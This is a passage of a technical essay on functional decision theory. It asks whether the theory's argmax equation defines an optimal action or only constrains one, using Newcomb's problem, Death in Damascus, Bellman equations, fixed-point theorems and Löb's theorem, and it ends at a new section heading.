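# Do the equations of functional decision theory define an optimal policy or only constrain it?

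## Functional decision theory and the equation in question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how good she judges it to be) by the probability that the outcome would follow from the action, and adds up the products. She then chooses the action with the highest total. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a version of this rule that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* to replace two older versions, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT).

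All three fit one formula:

$$\mathrm{EU}(a) := \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an action, the *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, *U* gives the utility of each, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The hooked arrow means "would lead to". The theories differ only in how they interpret this arrow, that is, in what else an agent should imagine changing when she imagines acting one way rather than another.

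### Newcomb's problem and three ways to compare actions

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if the prediction was that she would one-box. The contents of the boxes can no longer change. Dollars stand in for utility.

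| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, the agent judges each action by how good the news of it would be. The arrow becomes a conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that she takes the action. Given that she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same product a few pages later.) Given that she two-boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which is worth $11,000, so she one-boxes. EDT goes wrong because conditional probabilities reflect every correlation between action and outcome, including correlations she cannot use. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while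 smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would not remove it.

A CDT agent imagines changing her action and whatever it causes, while holding everything else fixed. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes. In Newcomb's problem her action doesn't affect the contents of box B, so she gives "full" the same probability *p* whichever action she considers. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever *p* is. The predictor can follow this argument too, so it usually leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000.

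Under FDT, the agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. The predictor's guess depends on that output, so when she imagines two-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor expected it. She therefore one-boxes. The lesion does not depend on the output, so she smokes. Her expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, though she calculates them differently.

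Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is rational, and many hold that the predictor merely rewards people for being irrational. A reader who thinks FDT is wrong to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem can still ask whether its equation defines an optimal policy or only constrains it.

### Decision functions, dependence and policies

An agent's decision function is the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, which maps what she believes and observes to what she does. Because it is a mathematical function, different physical systems can compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Given 6288 + 1048, both show 7336 without exchanging any signal, because both compute the same sum. The predictor need not be a copy of the agent, as long as it has a good model of how she reasons. An imperfect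 model weakens the link between the predictor's guess and the agent's action but does not remove it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. It holds between a function's output and everything that would differ if that output differed, whether for causal or logical reasons. Ordinary causation is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, she would have written something else had the display been different. Coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had the scribe bought a green one.

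The phrase "if that output differed" requires the agent to suppose something impossible, a counterpossible, because a fixed function cannot give a different output on the same input. As Topper (2020) describes it in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the agent must ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c* when in fact *f*(*x*) = *b*.

An action is what the agent does on one occasion, while a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. A policy is optimal if its expected utility is at least that of every other available policy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action. The two differ in the transparent Newcomb problem, where both boxes are see-through and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing B full.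 The agent may find B full or empty and has two actions in either case, so there are four policies, including "one-box if B is full, two-box if it is empty".

The idea of choosing whole policies is older than FDT's published equation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, named policy selection and logical counterfactuals (counterpossibles about what a fixed function or program outputs) as the two ideas most likely to improve on EDT and CDT. Yet the equation Yudkowsky and Soares print selects an action for a single observation. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent runs through policies, but they set it aside because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems. The form of a rule that picks one action at a time does not guarantee an optimal policy, so a claim that it produces one needs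 a separate argument.

### The do-operator

FDT uses a formal treatment of cause and effect developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl models the world as a graph in which each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps determine the second. His do-operator sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. Soares and Fallenstein describe doing this for an action by finding its node, cutting the incoming arrows, setting its value, and passing the change along the outgoing arrows.

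The same operation looks like this in equations. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes a version of the smoking lesion problem as four lines, one for each variable:

$$\begin{aligned}
G &:= f_G(\varepsilon_G) && \text{(lesion)}\\
A &:= f_A(G, \varepsilon_A) && \text{(smoking)}\\
Y &:= f_Y(G, A, \varepsilon_Y) && \text{(cancer)}\\
U &:= f_U(A, Y, \varepsilon_U) && \text{(utility)}
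\end{aligned}$$

The ε terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. The operation do(*A* = *a*) deletes the second line and replaces *A* with the constant *a* in the others. This can change cancer and utility, but not the lesion, because its line does not contain *A*. Conditioning on *A* = *a* instead keeps all four lines, so an agent who learns that she smokes revises her opinion about the lesion. If an intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, nothing else in the model changes, a property Sjölander calls consistency.

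*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) summarizes the difference between FDT and CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In CDT, the agent intervenes on the node for her physical act. In Newcomb's problem, that node has an arrow to the money she receives but none to the prediction, so the intervention doesn't change the prediction. In FDT, she intervenes one step upstream, on a node for the output of her decision function, which has arrows to both her act and the prediction.

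### Equation (4)

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a formula, the fourth numbered equation of their paper:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $P$ | The agent's probabilities, which cover facts about the world and also the outputs of mathematical functions |
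| $G$ | The graph of what depends on what, for causal or for logical reasons |
| $x$ | What the agent has observed |
| $\mathcal{A}$ and $a$ | The finite set of available actions, and one action from it |
| $V$ | The utility of the outcome |
| $\mathbb{E}(V \mid \dots)$ | The expected value of $V$ in the scenario described after the bar |
| $\mathrm{do}(\dots = a)$ | Pearl's operation, which sets the named variable to $a$ and recomputes what lies downstream in $G$ |
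| $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x})$ | A variable inside the agent's model that stands for the output of FDT on these inputs |
| $\operatorname{argmax}$ | The action that makes the expected value highest |
| $\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x)$ | The action that comes out |

For each action, an FDT agent supposes that FDT, run on exactly these inputs, outputs that action, and works out what else would change. She then outputs the action with the best result. A CDT agent conditions her probabilities on the observation *x*, but an FDT agent uses *x* to pick the variable she intervenes on, so she intervenes on one node if she sees a full box and on a different node if she sees an empty one. The equation takes the graph *G* as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet has a general method for finding it, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

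FDT appears on the left of the equation as what the equation is supposed to deliver, and on the right inside the expression that delivers it. Underlining turns a value into part of a name, so if *x* is 3, then *Z* followed by an underlined *x* is the variable called *Z*3. The underlined expression is thus a label in the agent's model, while the plain one is the action produced, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers in a footnote not to confuse them. They consider the self-reference harmless, since an agent can have a variable for a value without knowing the value. Topper drops the underlining, writes the function the same way on both sides, and explains that the one on the right is a variable because its value is not yet known.

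The circularity is partly a matter of notation. Levinstein and Soares put the expected utility of an act on the left, so the function's name appears only on the right, and add in prose that the agent should perform the act with the highest expected utility. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives the agent's algorithm a separate symbol, δ, and has the agent ask what would follow if δ ranked a given option highest. Neither version removes the circularity for an agent who follows FDT. In Kocurek's version, substituting FDT for δ puts its name back on both sides.

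### Two readings

There are two ways to read an equation of this shape. On the definitional reading, one can evaluate the right side without knowing the left side, and the result is FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*). On the fixed-point reading, the equation is a condition that a policy must satisfy, just as a number may satisfy *x* = *F*(*x*), and there may be no such policy, one or many. Yudkowsky and Soares don't name either reading.

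Whether the equations are a definition or a condition determines whether FDT gives advice. A definition yields a recommendation once the agent supplies *P*, *G* and *x* (with some rule for ties). A condition may rule out every policy, or it may allow several, possibly including bad ones, and leave the agent to choose among them. Both failures occur in the older theories when the agent has beliefs about her own action and those beliefs have to match what she does. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an EDT agent who is certain that she will one-box cannot condition on two-boxing, because she gives it probability zero, so she one-boxes. An agent certain of two-boxing two-boxes for the same reason. Both agents' beliefs match their actions, so the requirement allows either action and gives no way to choose between them.

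In Death in Damascus, a problem with no answer under CDT, Death has correctly predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. CDT recommends Aleppo if she is certain that she will stay in Damascus, and Damascus if she is certain that she will go to Aleppo, so she cannot be certain of an action and have CDT recommend it. Whether equation (4) can fail in either way depends on what information about its output is needed to compute its right side.

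Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how to read their equations, though they divide the possibilities differently. They write that their equation for EDT can be read in at least three ways: as a constraint on the probabilities that go with the hooked arrow, as advice on what a world-model should contain and how to build hypothetical scenarios from it, or as a step-by-step procedure that a person or a machine could carry out. They repeat the remark for CDT. They do not repeat the list for FDT, but they introduce equation (4) as "a decision procedure" and say in their conclusion that the theory yields a concrete step-by-step procedure, given a model of the world and an account of subjunctive dependence.

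The procedural language favours the definitional reading, since a procedure that needed its own result as an input could not start. They use the word "constraint" for a limit on the agent's probabilities, on what she may believe would follow from each action, so the word does not favour the fixed-point reading. That reading constrains the function's output, and nothing in their list of three does that.

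## When an equation defines its unknown and when it only constrains it

An equation with the same unknown on both sides can have one solution, many, or none. Only 2 satisfies *x* = *x*/2 + 1, every number satisfies *x* = *x*, and no number satisfies *x* = *x* + 1. All three equations have the form *x* = *F*(*x*). Equation (4) has this form too, so its form alone does not show whether it determines a single action.

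### Explicit, recursive and implicit definitions

An explicit definition equates a new term with an expression that does not contain it. Even such a definition can fail. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), an expression defines a name only if one can prove that exactly one thing fits it. "The largest whole number" fails because nothing fits it, and "the number whose square is 4" fails because 2 and −2 both do. "The action with the highest expected value" also fails whenever two actions tie for the highest value, because both fit it.

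A recursive definition uses the new term on both sides. The standard example is the definition of powers:

$$m^0 = 1, \qquad m^{n+1} = m^n \cdot m$$

2³ is 2² · 2, 2² is 2¹ · 2, and so on down to 2⁰, which is 1. The exponent drops at each step, so the calculation ends. The circularity is only on the surface, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, because a theorem of arithmetic converts the pair of equations into an explicit definition. The starting value *m*⁰ = 1 is essential because, without it, the function 5 · *m*ⁿ satisfies the remaining equation just as well as *m*ⁿ does.

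An implicit definition states a condition, and the new term stands for whatever satisfies it. The definition succeeds only if exactly one thing satisfies that condition, given the facts already settled. In 1900 the logician Alessandro Padoa pointed out that one can show such a definition fails by producing two different solutions that agree on all those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* observes that a recursive definition is also implicit, since its equations can be treated as the condition.

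Some implicit definitions succeed without any starting value. Suppose a property *G* applies to 0 if and only if it applies to 0 or to 1, and applies to 1 if and only if it applies to neither. Evaluating the right side of either condition requires already knowing which numbers have *G*. But there are only four combinations to try, and only the one where 0 has *G* and 1 does not satisfies both conditions. An equation can be a fixed-point condition and still determine its unknown, provided someone checks that exactly one candidate meets it.

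The encyclopedia also gives an example in which this check fails. It defines a property *G* that applies to Socrates, to Plato if *G* applies to Plato, and to Aristotle if *G* does not apply to Aristotle. Socrates has the property. The definition is consistent with supposing that Plato has it and equally with supposing that he lacks it. Either supposition about Aristotle leads to its opposite. The EDT agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain of her own action is like Plato, and the CDT agent in Death in Damascus is like Aristotle.

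Some philosophers keep circular definitions of this kind and treat them as rules for revising a guess about which things have *G*. If the first guess is that everything has *G*, the rule returns Socrates and Plato, then Socrates, Plato and Aristotle, then Socrates and Plato again. Socrates is included at every step. Repeated revision does not settle the other two cases, because Aristotle is alternately included and excluded forever, and Plato keeps whatever status the first guess gave him.

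### The Bellman equation with and without discounting

The same contrast appears in dynamic programming, the mathematics of making choices in sequence. Its central equation, the Bellman equation, sets the value of a situation equal to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next situation. If an action leads back to the same situation, the same unknown appears on both sides of the equation.

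Suppose an agent in a room has two options each day. She can leave, collect 1 and end the problem, or she can stay, collect nothing and face the same choice tomorrow. If she discounts the future so that a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same reward today, the value *v* of being in the room satisfies

$$v = \max(1,\; 0.9\,v)$$

In the equation *v* = max(1, 0.9*v*), the maximum is at least 1, so *v* is at least 1. If *v* were greater than 1, it would have to equal 0.9*v*, but only 0 equals 0.9 times itself. The only solution is therefore 1. An agent can find it by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right side. A guess of 10 becomes 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and after 22 rounds it reaches 1 and stays there.

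Without discounting, the equation becomes

$$v = \max(1,\; v)$$

and every number from 1 upwards satisfies it. The agent can never collect more than 1, so the true value is still 1, but the equation holds equally well for 5. If she acts on the value 5, staying looks worth 5 and leaving looks worth 1, so she stays every day and collects nothing. Even the true value doesn't protect her. With *v* = 1, staying and leaving look equally good, and if she breaks the tie in favour of staying every day, she again collects nothing.

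The equation lacks a starting value, just as the definition of powers would without *m*⁰ = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always staying must satisfy *v* = 0.9*v*, so it is 0. Without discounting, the equation becomes *v* = *v*, which is true of any number.

A slightly larger problem, in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), has two states, *x* and *y*. Staying put gives a reward of 0 and switching gives −1. Switching never helps, so the true value of both states is 0, but any two values that differ by no more than 1 solve the undiscounted equations. If an agent in *x* uses the values 0 for *x* and 1 for *y*, switching looks worth −1 + 1 = 0, the same as staying, so the equations allow her to switch and lose 1 for no gain.

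Bertsekas (2016) notes in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* that the Bellman equation can have several solutions in undiscounted problems, including some popular ones, and that in exceptional cases the optimal value is not a solution at all. With discounting and bounded rewards, the optimal value is the only bounded solution. The restriction to bounded solutions matters because, as *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020) points out, discounting alone does not guarantee uniqueness when there are infinitely many states. For example, if an agent walks down an endless corridor with no rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the value at step *n* must be 0.9 times the value at step *n* + 1. The true value, 0 everywhere, satisfies this, but so does a value that grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at every step.

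One repair is to add a condition that supplies the missing starting value. *Economic Networks* (2022) considers the shortest path through a network, with no discounting. The equation there has a unique solution among functions that give the destination a value of 0. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) reaches a similar result for agents that learn tasks stated in a formal logic of time. Without discounting, a solution is the true value if it assigns 0 to every state in a trap (a group of states with no exit and no success inside it). Without that condition, the extra solutions can lead to worse actions.

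All of these results compare the equation's solutions with a true value defined independently of the equation. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) first assign every policy a lifetime cost, then call a policy optimal if no other policy has a lower one, and only then ask whether solving the Bellman equation yields an optimal policy. They prove that if the lowest cost exists and is the equation's only solution in the relevant class, the optimal policies are exactly those that attain the minimum in the equation at that solution. Their framework also requires each policy's own equation to have exactly one solution. The undiscounted room does not meet this requirement, because the equation for always staying has infinitely many solutions.

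A fixed-point reading of FDT also needs to separate satisfying equation (4) from being optimal. If "optimal" meant only "satisfies equation (4)", every solution would be optimal by definition, with no need to prove how good it was.

### What four fixed-point theorems deliver

Banach's theorem explains why discounting gives the equation exactly one solution. The theorem applies to a contraction, an operation that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed number below 1. If the space has no missing limits, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to that fixed point. In the discounted room, guesses of 10 and 20 become 9 and 18, so the gap between them falls from 10 to 9. In the undiscounted room, both guesses stay the same. Peng and colleagues describe this theorem as the standard way to prove optimality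 results in dynamic programming, though their own proofs use a weaker condition.

Brouwer's theorem requires less, but it guarantees only that at least one fixed point exists. It applies to any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex region of finite-dimensional space into itself. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) On the numbers from 0 to 1, the function 1 − *x* has only the fixed point ½, while the function *x* leaves every point fixed. Applying a function repeatedly may not lead to a fixed point. Starting from 0, repeatedly applying 1 − *x* gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

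Kakutani's theorem extends this to operations that return a set of points instead of a single one, which suits decision problems because several choices can tie for best. If each set is convex and non-empty, and limits of permitted choices are themselves permitted, some point belongs to the set returned for it. Death in Damascus is an example, if the two cities are otherwise alike. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to going to Aleppo. If *p* is above ½, CDT recommends Damascus, and if *p* is below ½, it recommends Aleppo. At exactly ½ it permits either city, and so any way of randomising between them. The only fixed point is therefore *p* = ½. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that finite games have equilibria. A game can have several equilibria, and one can be worse for every player than another.

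Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems do not apply directly to a list of separate actions. An operation that swaps Aleppo and Damascus, for example, has no fixed point unless the agent can randomise. The set of actions in equation (4) is finite, so a proof that used either theorem to show that the equation always has a solution would first have to add randomised actions. Even then, it would not show whether the solution is unique or good.

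Kleene's second recursion theorem is about programs. Take any computable recipe *g* that accepts the code of a program and an input. The theorem guarantees a program with code *e* that behaves, on every input *y*, exactly as the recipe does when given *e* itself:

$$\varphi_e(y) = g(e, y)$$

Here φₑ is the function that program *e* computes. In practice, a programmer can write "take my own code and do the following with it" and be sure that some program does that. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues informally call this technique "quining" in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

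The theorem does not guarantee that the program does anything useful. Suppose the recipe is "run program *e* on *y* and add 1 to the result". Some program fits this recipe, but if that program ever returned a number *n*, it would also have to return *n* + 1, so it never returns anything. If the recipe is "work out which action is worst and take it", some program has full access to its own code and takes the worst action. An FDT agent that is a program can obtain a description of itself this way, but whether it chooses well depends on the recipe.

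### Löb's theorem and the fixed-point theorem of provability logic

A fixed-point theorem in logic establishes uniqueness without any notion of distance. Let the unknown be a sentence *A*. Every sentence satisfies "*A* if and only if *A*", as in Plato's case, and no sentence satisfies "*A* if and only if not *A*", as in Aristotle's.

Let □*A* mean that *A* is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence a code number, which makes □*A* itself a sentence of arithmetic. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if *A* is equivalent to □*A*. At first, the equivalence seems to allow *A* to be either true and provable or false and unprovable.

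Martin Löb showed that *A* must be provable. His theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □*A* → *A* ("if *A* is provable, then *A*"), it also proves *A*. The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents it, starts from a result of Gödel's that supplies a sentence *B* for which arithmetic proves

$$B \leftrightarrow (\Box B \rightarrow A)$$

Arithmetic can then prove each of the following lines:

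$$\begin{aligned}
1.\;& \Box B \rightarrow \Box(\Box B \rightarrow A) && \text{(from the equivalence for } B)\\
2.\;& \Box B \rightarrow (\Box\Box B \rightarrow \Box A) && \text{(provability carries over implications)}\\
3.\;& \Box B \rightarrow \Box\Box B && \text{(what is provable is provably provable)}\\
4.\;& \Box B \rightarrow \Box A && \text{(from 2 and 3)}\\
5.\;& \Box B \rightarrow A && \text{(from 4 and the assumption } \Box A \rightarrow A)\\
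6.\;& B && \text{(from 5 and the equivalence for } B)\\
7.\;& \Box B && \text{(because line 6 has a proof)}\\
8.\;& A && \text{(from 5 and 7)}
\end{aligned}$$

If arithmetic proves that *A* is equivalent to □*A*, it proves □*A* → *A*, so by Löb's theorem it proves *A*. Every solution is therefore provable, and hence equivalent to 0 = 0. Logicians count equivalent sentences as one solution, so the equation *A* ↔ □*A* has exactly one.

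Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general result in 1975. It concerns any condition "*p* if and only if φ(*p*)" in which every occurrence of the unknown *p* in φ(*p*) lies inside a □. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, calls such a formula φ(*p*) "modalized in *p*". The theorem states that each such condition has a solution that does not contain *p*, that any two solutions are provably equivalent, and that a mechanical procedure finds one.

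The reason becomes visible if one works out truth values level by level, a method that the Alignment Forum's *fixed point theorem of provability logic* uses. Number the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and count □*A* as true at a level if *A* is true at every lower level. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so □*A* is true there whatever *A* is. That gives the starting value, and the rest follows:

| Condition on *A* | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Solution |
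| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A* iff □*A* | true | true | true | 0 = 0 |
| *A* iff not □*A* | false | true | true | "Arithmetic is consistent" |
| *A* iff □(not *A*) | true | false | false | "Arithmetic is inconsistent" |

Gödel used the condition in the middle row to prove his incompleteness theorem. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) gives the solution in the bottom row. The levels are only a way of calculating, but results by Krister Segerberg and Robert Solovay link models of this kind to what Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability.

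Without the □, the value of *A* at level 0 would depend on itself. With the □, the value at each level depends only on lower levels, just as *m*ⁿ⁺¹ depends on *m*ⁿ, so there is at most one solution. If two solutions differed, there would be a lowest level at which they did. But they would agree at all lower levels, and the right side of the condition depends on nothing else about *A*, so they would have to agree at that level too. van Benthem, in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, shows that this argument works for any operator whose value at a point depends only on points further along an order with no infinite chains. He compares it with the recursion theorem of set theory (not Kleene's), which guarantees that recursive definitions work.

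Replacing "*A* if and only if *A*" with "*A* if and only if *A* is provable" makes the solution unique by changing the condition, not by selecting among the solutions of the original. The two conditions differ because arithmetic cannot in general prove that whatever is provable is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that a particular sentence is true if provable only when it already proves that sentence.

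A unique solution is not necessarily a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. LaVictoire and colleagues consider a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Against a copy of itself, it faces the condition in the top row of the table, so both copies cooperate. A program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent defects faces the condition in the bottom row when it plays a copy of itself. That condition also has exactly one solution, but the solution is a false sentence (assuming arithmetic is consistent), so both copies defect.

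## The equation read as a definition

An agent who uses equation (4) to find an action must be able to evaluate the right side of the equation before she knows the answer. On the definitional reading, she can do this because the expression on the right that looks like the answer is only a label for the answer.

### A name on the right, a value on the left

The underlined FDT(<u>*P*</u>, <u>*G*</u>, <u>*x*</u>) in equation (4) refers to the agent's own decision, but the agent doesn't need to know that decision in advance. Fiona, the FDT agent whose choices Yudkowsky and Soares work through, sets it to each action in turn and then takes the best one. A shopkeeper could choose a price the same way, using a spreadsheet with a cell labelled "the price I will charge". She enters $5 and then $6, reads off the profit each time, and charges whichever price did better.

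Unlike the shopkeeper's label, this one mentions *P*, which contains the variable that bears the label, so *P* has to contain a description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this is harmless, partly on the basis of Kleene's theorem, which shows that such a *P* can exist but doesn't guarantee that Fiona's calculation ends. Her calculation ends because she doesn't run the function she names. Instead, once for each action, she gives the variable a value and follows the graph's arrows. If she and the predictor each tried to predict the other by simulation, neither would finish.

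Levinstein and Soares come close to stating the definitional reading in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they call FDT a deterministic function and say that its output is fully determined once it has a graph, a utility function and a probability distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares also write equation (4) with the sign ":=", which supports this reading. Sjölander uses that sign in causal models for an assignment that runs only from right to left, unlike an ordinary equality. Where Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona "solves" the equation, she calculates an expected value for each action and takes the action with the highest, although the word might suggest a search for a fixed point.

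### Newcomb's problem step by step

In Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem, the variable for her function's output has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor gets it right this time, which has probability 0.99. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the box and the act together determine the payoff. She sets the variable to each value in turn and follows the arrows:

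| | Variable set to "one-box" | Variable set to "two-box" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her act | One-box | Two-box |
| Box B if the predictor is right (0.99) | Full | Empty |
| Payoff in that case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Box B if the predictor is wrong (0.01) | Empty | Full |
| Payoff in that case | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Expected payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The first total is higher, so FDT(*P*, *G*) is "one-box". (The *x* drops out because she observes nothing relevant.)

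This table does not include *r*, the probability that Fiona gives to one-boxing. Her probability that box B is full is 0.01 + 0.98*r*, which is 0.99 if she is certain that she will one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that an agent so sure of a full box should change her mind and take both. They reply that when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines her function returning "two-box", and therefore a box that is probably empty. The do-operator overwrites *r* with 1 or 0, so the right side of equation (4) yields one-boxing whatever *r* was. Seen as an operation that takes a belief about the output and returns an output, the right side is constant and so has exactly one fixed point. The two readings of the equation therefore select the same action in Newcomb's problem.

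CDT's equation also has an argmax on the right, but in Death in Damascus its result changes with the agent's belief about what she will do. In Levinstein and Soares's version, she values her life at $1,000 and must pay $1 to flee from Damascus to Aleppo. Under CDT she holds Death's location fixed, so staying is worth $1,000 times the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth $1,000 times the probability that he is in Damascus, minus $1. Under FDT she imagines Death following her to either city.

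| Her probability of staying | CDT: stay | CDT: flee | FDT: stay | FDT: flee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 | $0 | −$1 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 | $0 | −$1 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $99 | $0 | −$1 |

The CDT agent needs a further procedure to move her belief to 0.5005, where the two options are equally good. Fiona stays regardless of what she believed beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that FDT doesn't need such procedures, and the table supports this claim for a problem with a single decision variable, like this one.

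### The graph as an input

The definition works only once someone has supplied *G*. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a version that does without it:

$$\mathrm{FDT}^*(P, x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathtt{true}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

The operator "true" takes a logical sentence and changes *P* to represent a scenario in which the sentence holds. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are famous unproved claims about prime numbers.) They admit that they do not know how to define this operator, so they instead use Pearl's do-operator with *G*, a graph of how a change in one logical variable affects all the others.

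They also mention the possibility of conditioning on the output instead of intervening on it, but nobody has a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework that conditions on the agent's action and claims to keep some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals. The agent's beliefs about its own policy are tied to its beliefs about its environment, so its choice is evidence about similar agents. This removes the need for *G*, but the evaluation then depends partly on the agent's beliefs about itself, whereas the do-operator overwrites the belief about the output in question. Topper keeps the counterfactuals but puts them inside *P*, and concludes that an optimal algorithm depends on constructing an adequate *P*.

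The graph largely determines the answer. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people two-box. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this draws no arrow from her function's output to the prediction. Box B is then equally likely to be full whichever action she considers, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, where the graph includes that arrow and FDT takes one box.

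An agent who doesn't know which graph is right can average over several. In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares give the general formula:

$$U_{\mathrm{fdt}}(a) = \sum_i \sum_s P(G_i)\, P\left(s \mid \mathrm{do}_i(\mathrm{fdt}(P,G) = a)\right) u(o[a,s])$$

Each *G*ᵢ is a possible graph, doᵢ is the do-operator for that graph, *s* is a state of the world, and *u*(*o*[*a*, *s*]) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. Suppose she gives probability *g* to the usual Newcomb graph and 1 − *g* to the eye-colour graph. One-boxing is $979,000 better on the Newcomb graph and $1,000 worse on the eye-colour graph, so she one-boxes if *g* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. She can now be uncertain which graph is right, but she still needs a list of candidates and a probability for each.

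Murder Lesion, a problem that the philosopher James Joyce has discussed at length, shows how much a modeller may have to add. An agent can shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and also makes them miss. Shooting is worth −30 to someone with the lesion and 10 to someone without it, and holding fire is worth 0. The obvious graph has an arrow from the lesion to the choice. Levinstein and Soares point out that no such arrow can lead to the FDT variable, because a lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns. They therefore add a detail that the original story lacks. With probability *y* the agent shoots or holds fire automatically, and otherwise she does what FDT recommends. Shooting is then worth

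$$(1-y)\,(0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 10) = 2(1-y)$$

more than holding fire, so FDT recommends shooting. They grant that other ways of filling in the story would give different problems with different correct answers.

For CDT, an experimenter can test how outcomes depend on actions. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe a randomised trial in which the experimenter assigns actions to similar agents facing the same decision and records how they fare. No comparable trial exists for FDT, because nobody can make a fixed function return a different output. They call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and say it is not yet clear, even in principle, how an agent could learn what she needs to know.

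A usable graph must also contain no loops, because the do-operator needs an order in which to recompute the variables. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem fills box B if and only if it expects that the agent will in fact one-box, whether she sees B full or empty. An agent who one-boxes only on seeing B empty then makes every prediction false. The graph has a loop because her action depends on the prediction, which depends on her action. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on her decision rule, meaning how she would respond to each observation. Yudkowsky and Soares's version already does this, because the prediction depends only on what she would do on seeing B full.

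### Beliefs about the agent's own output

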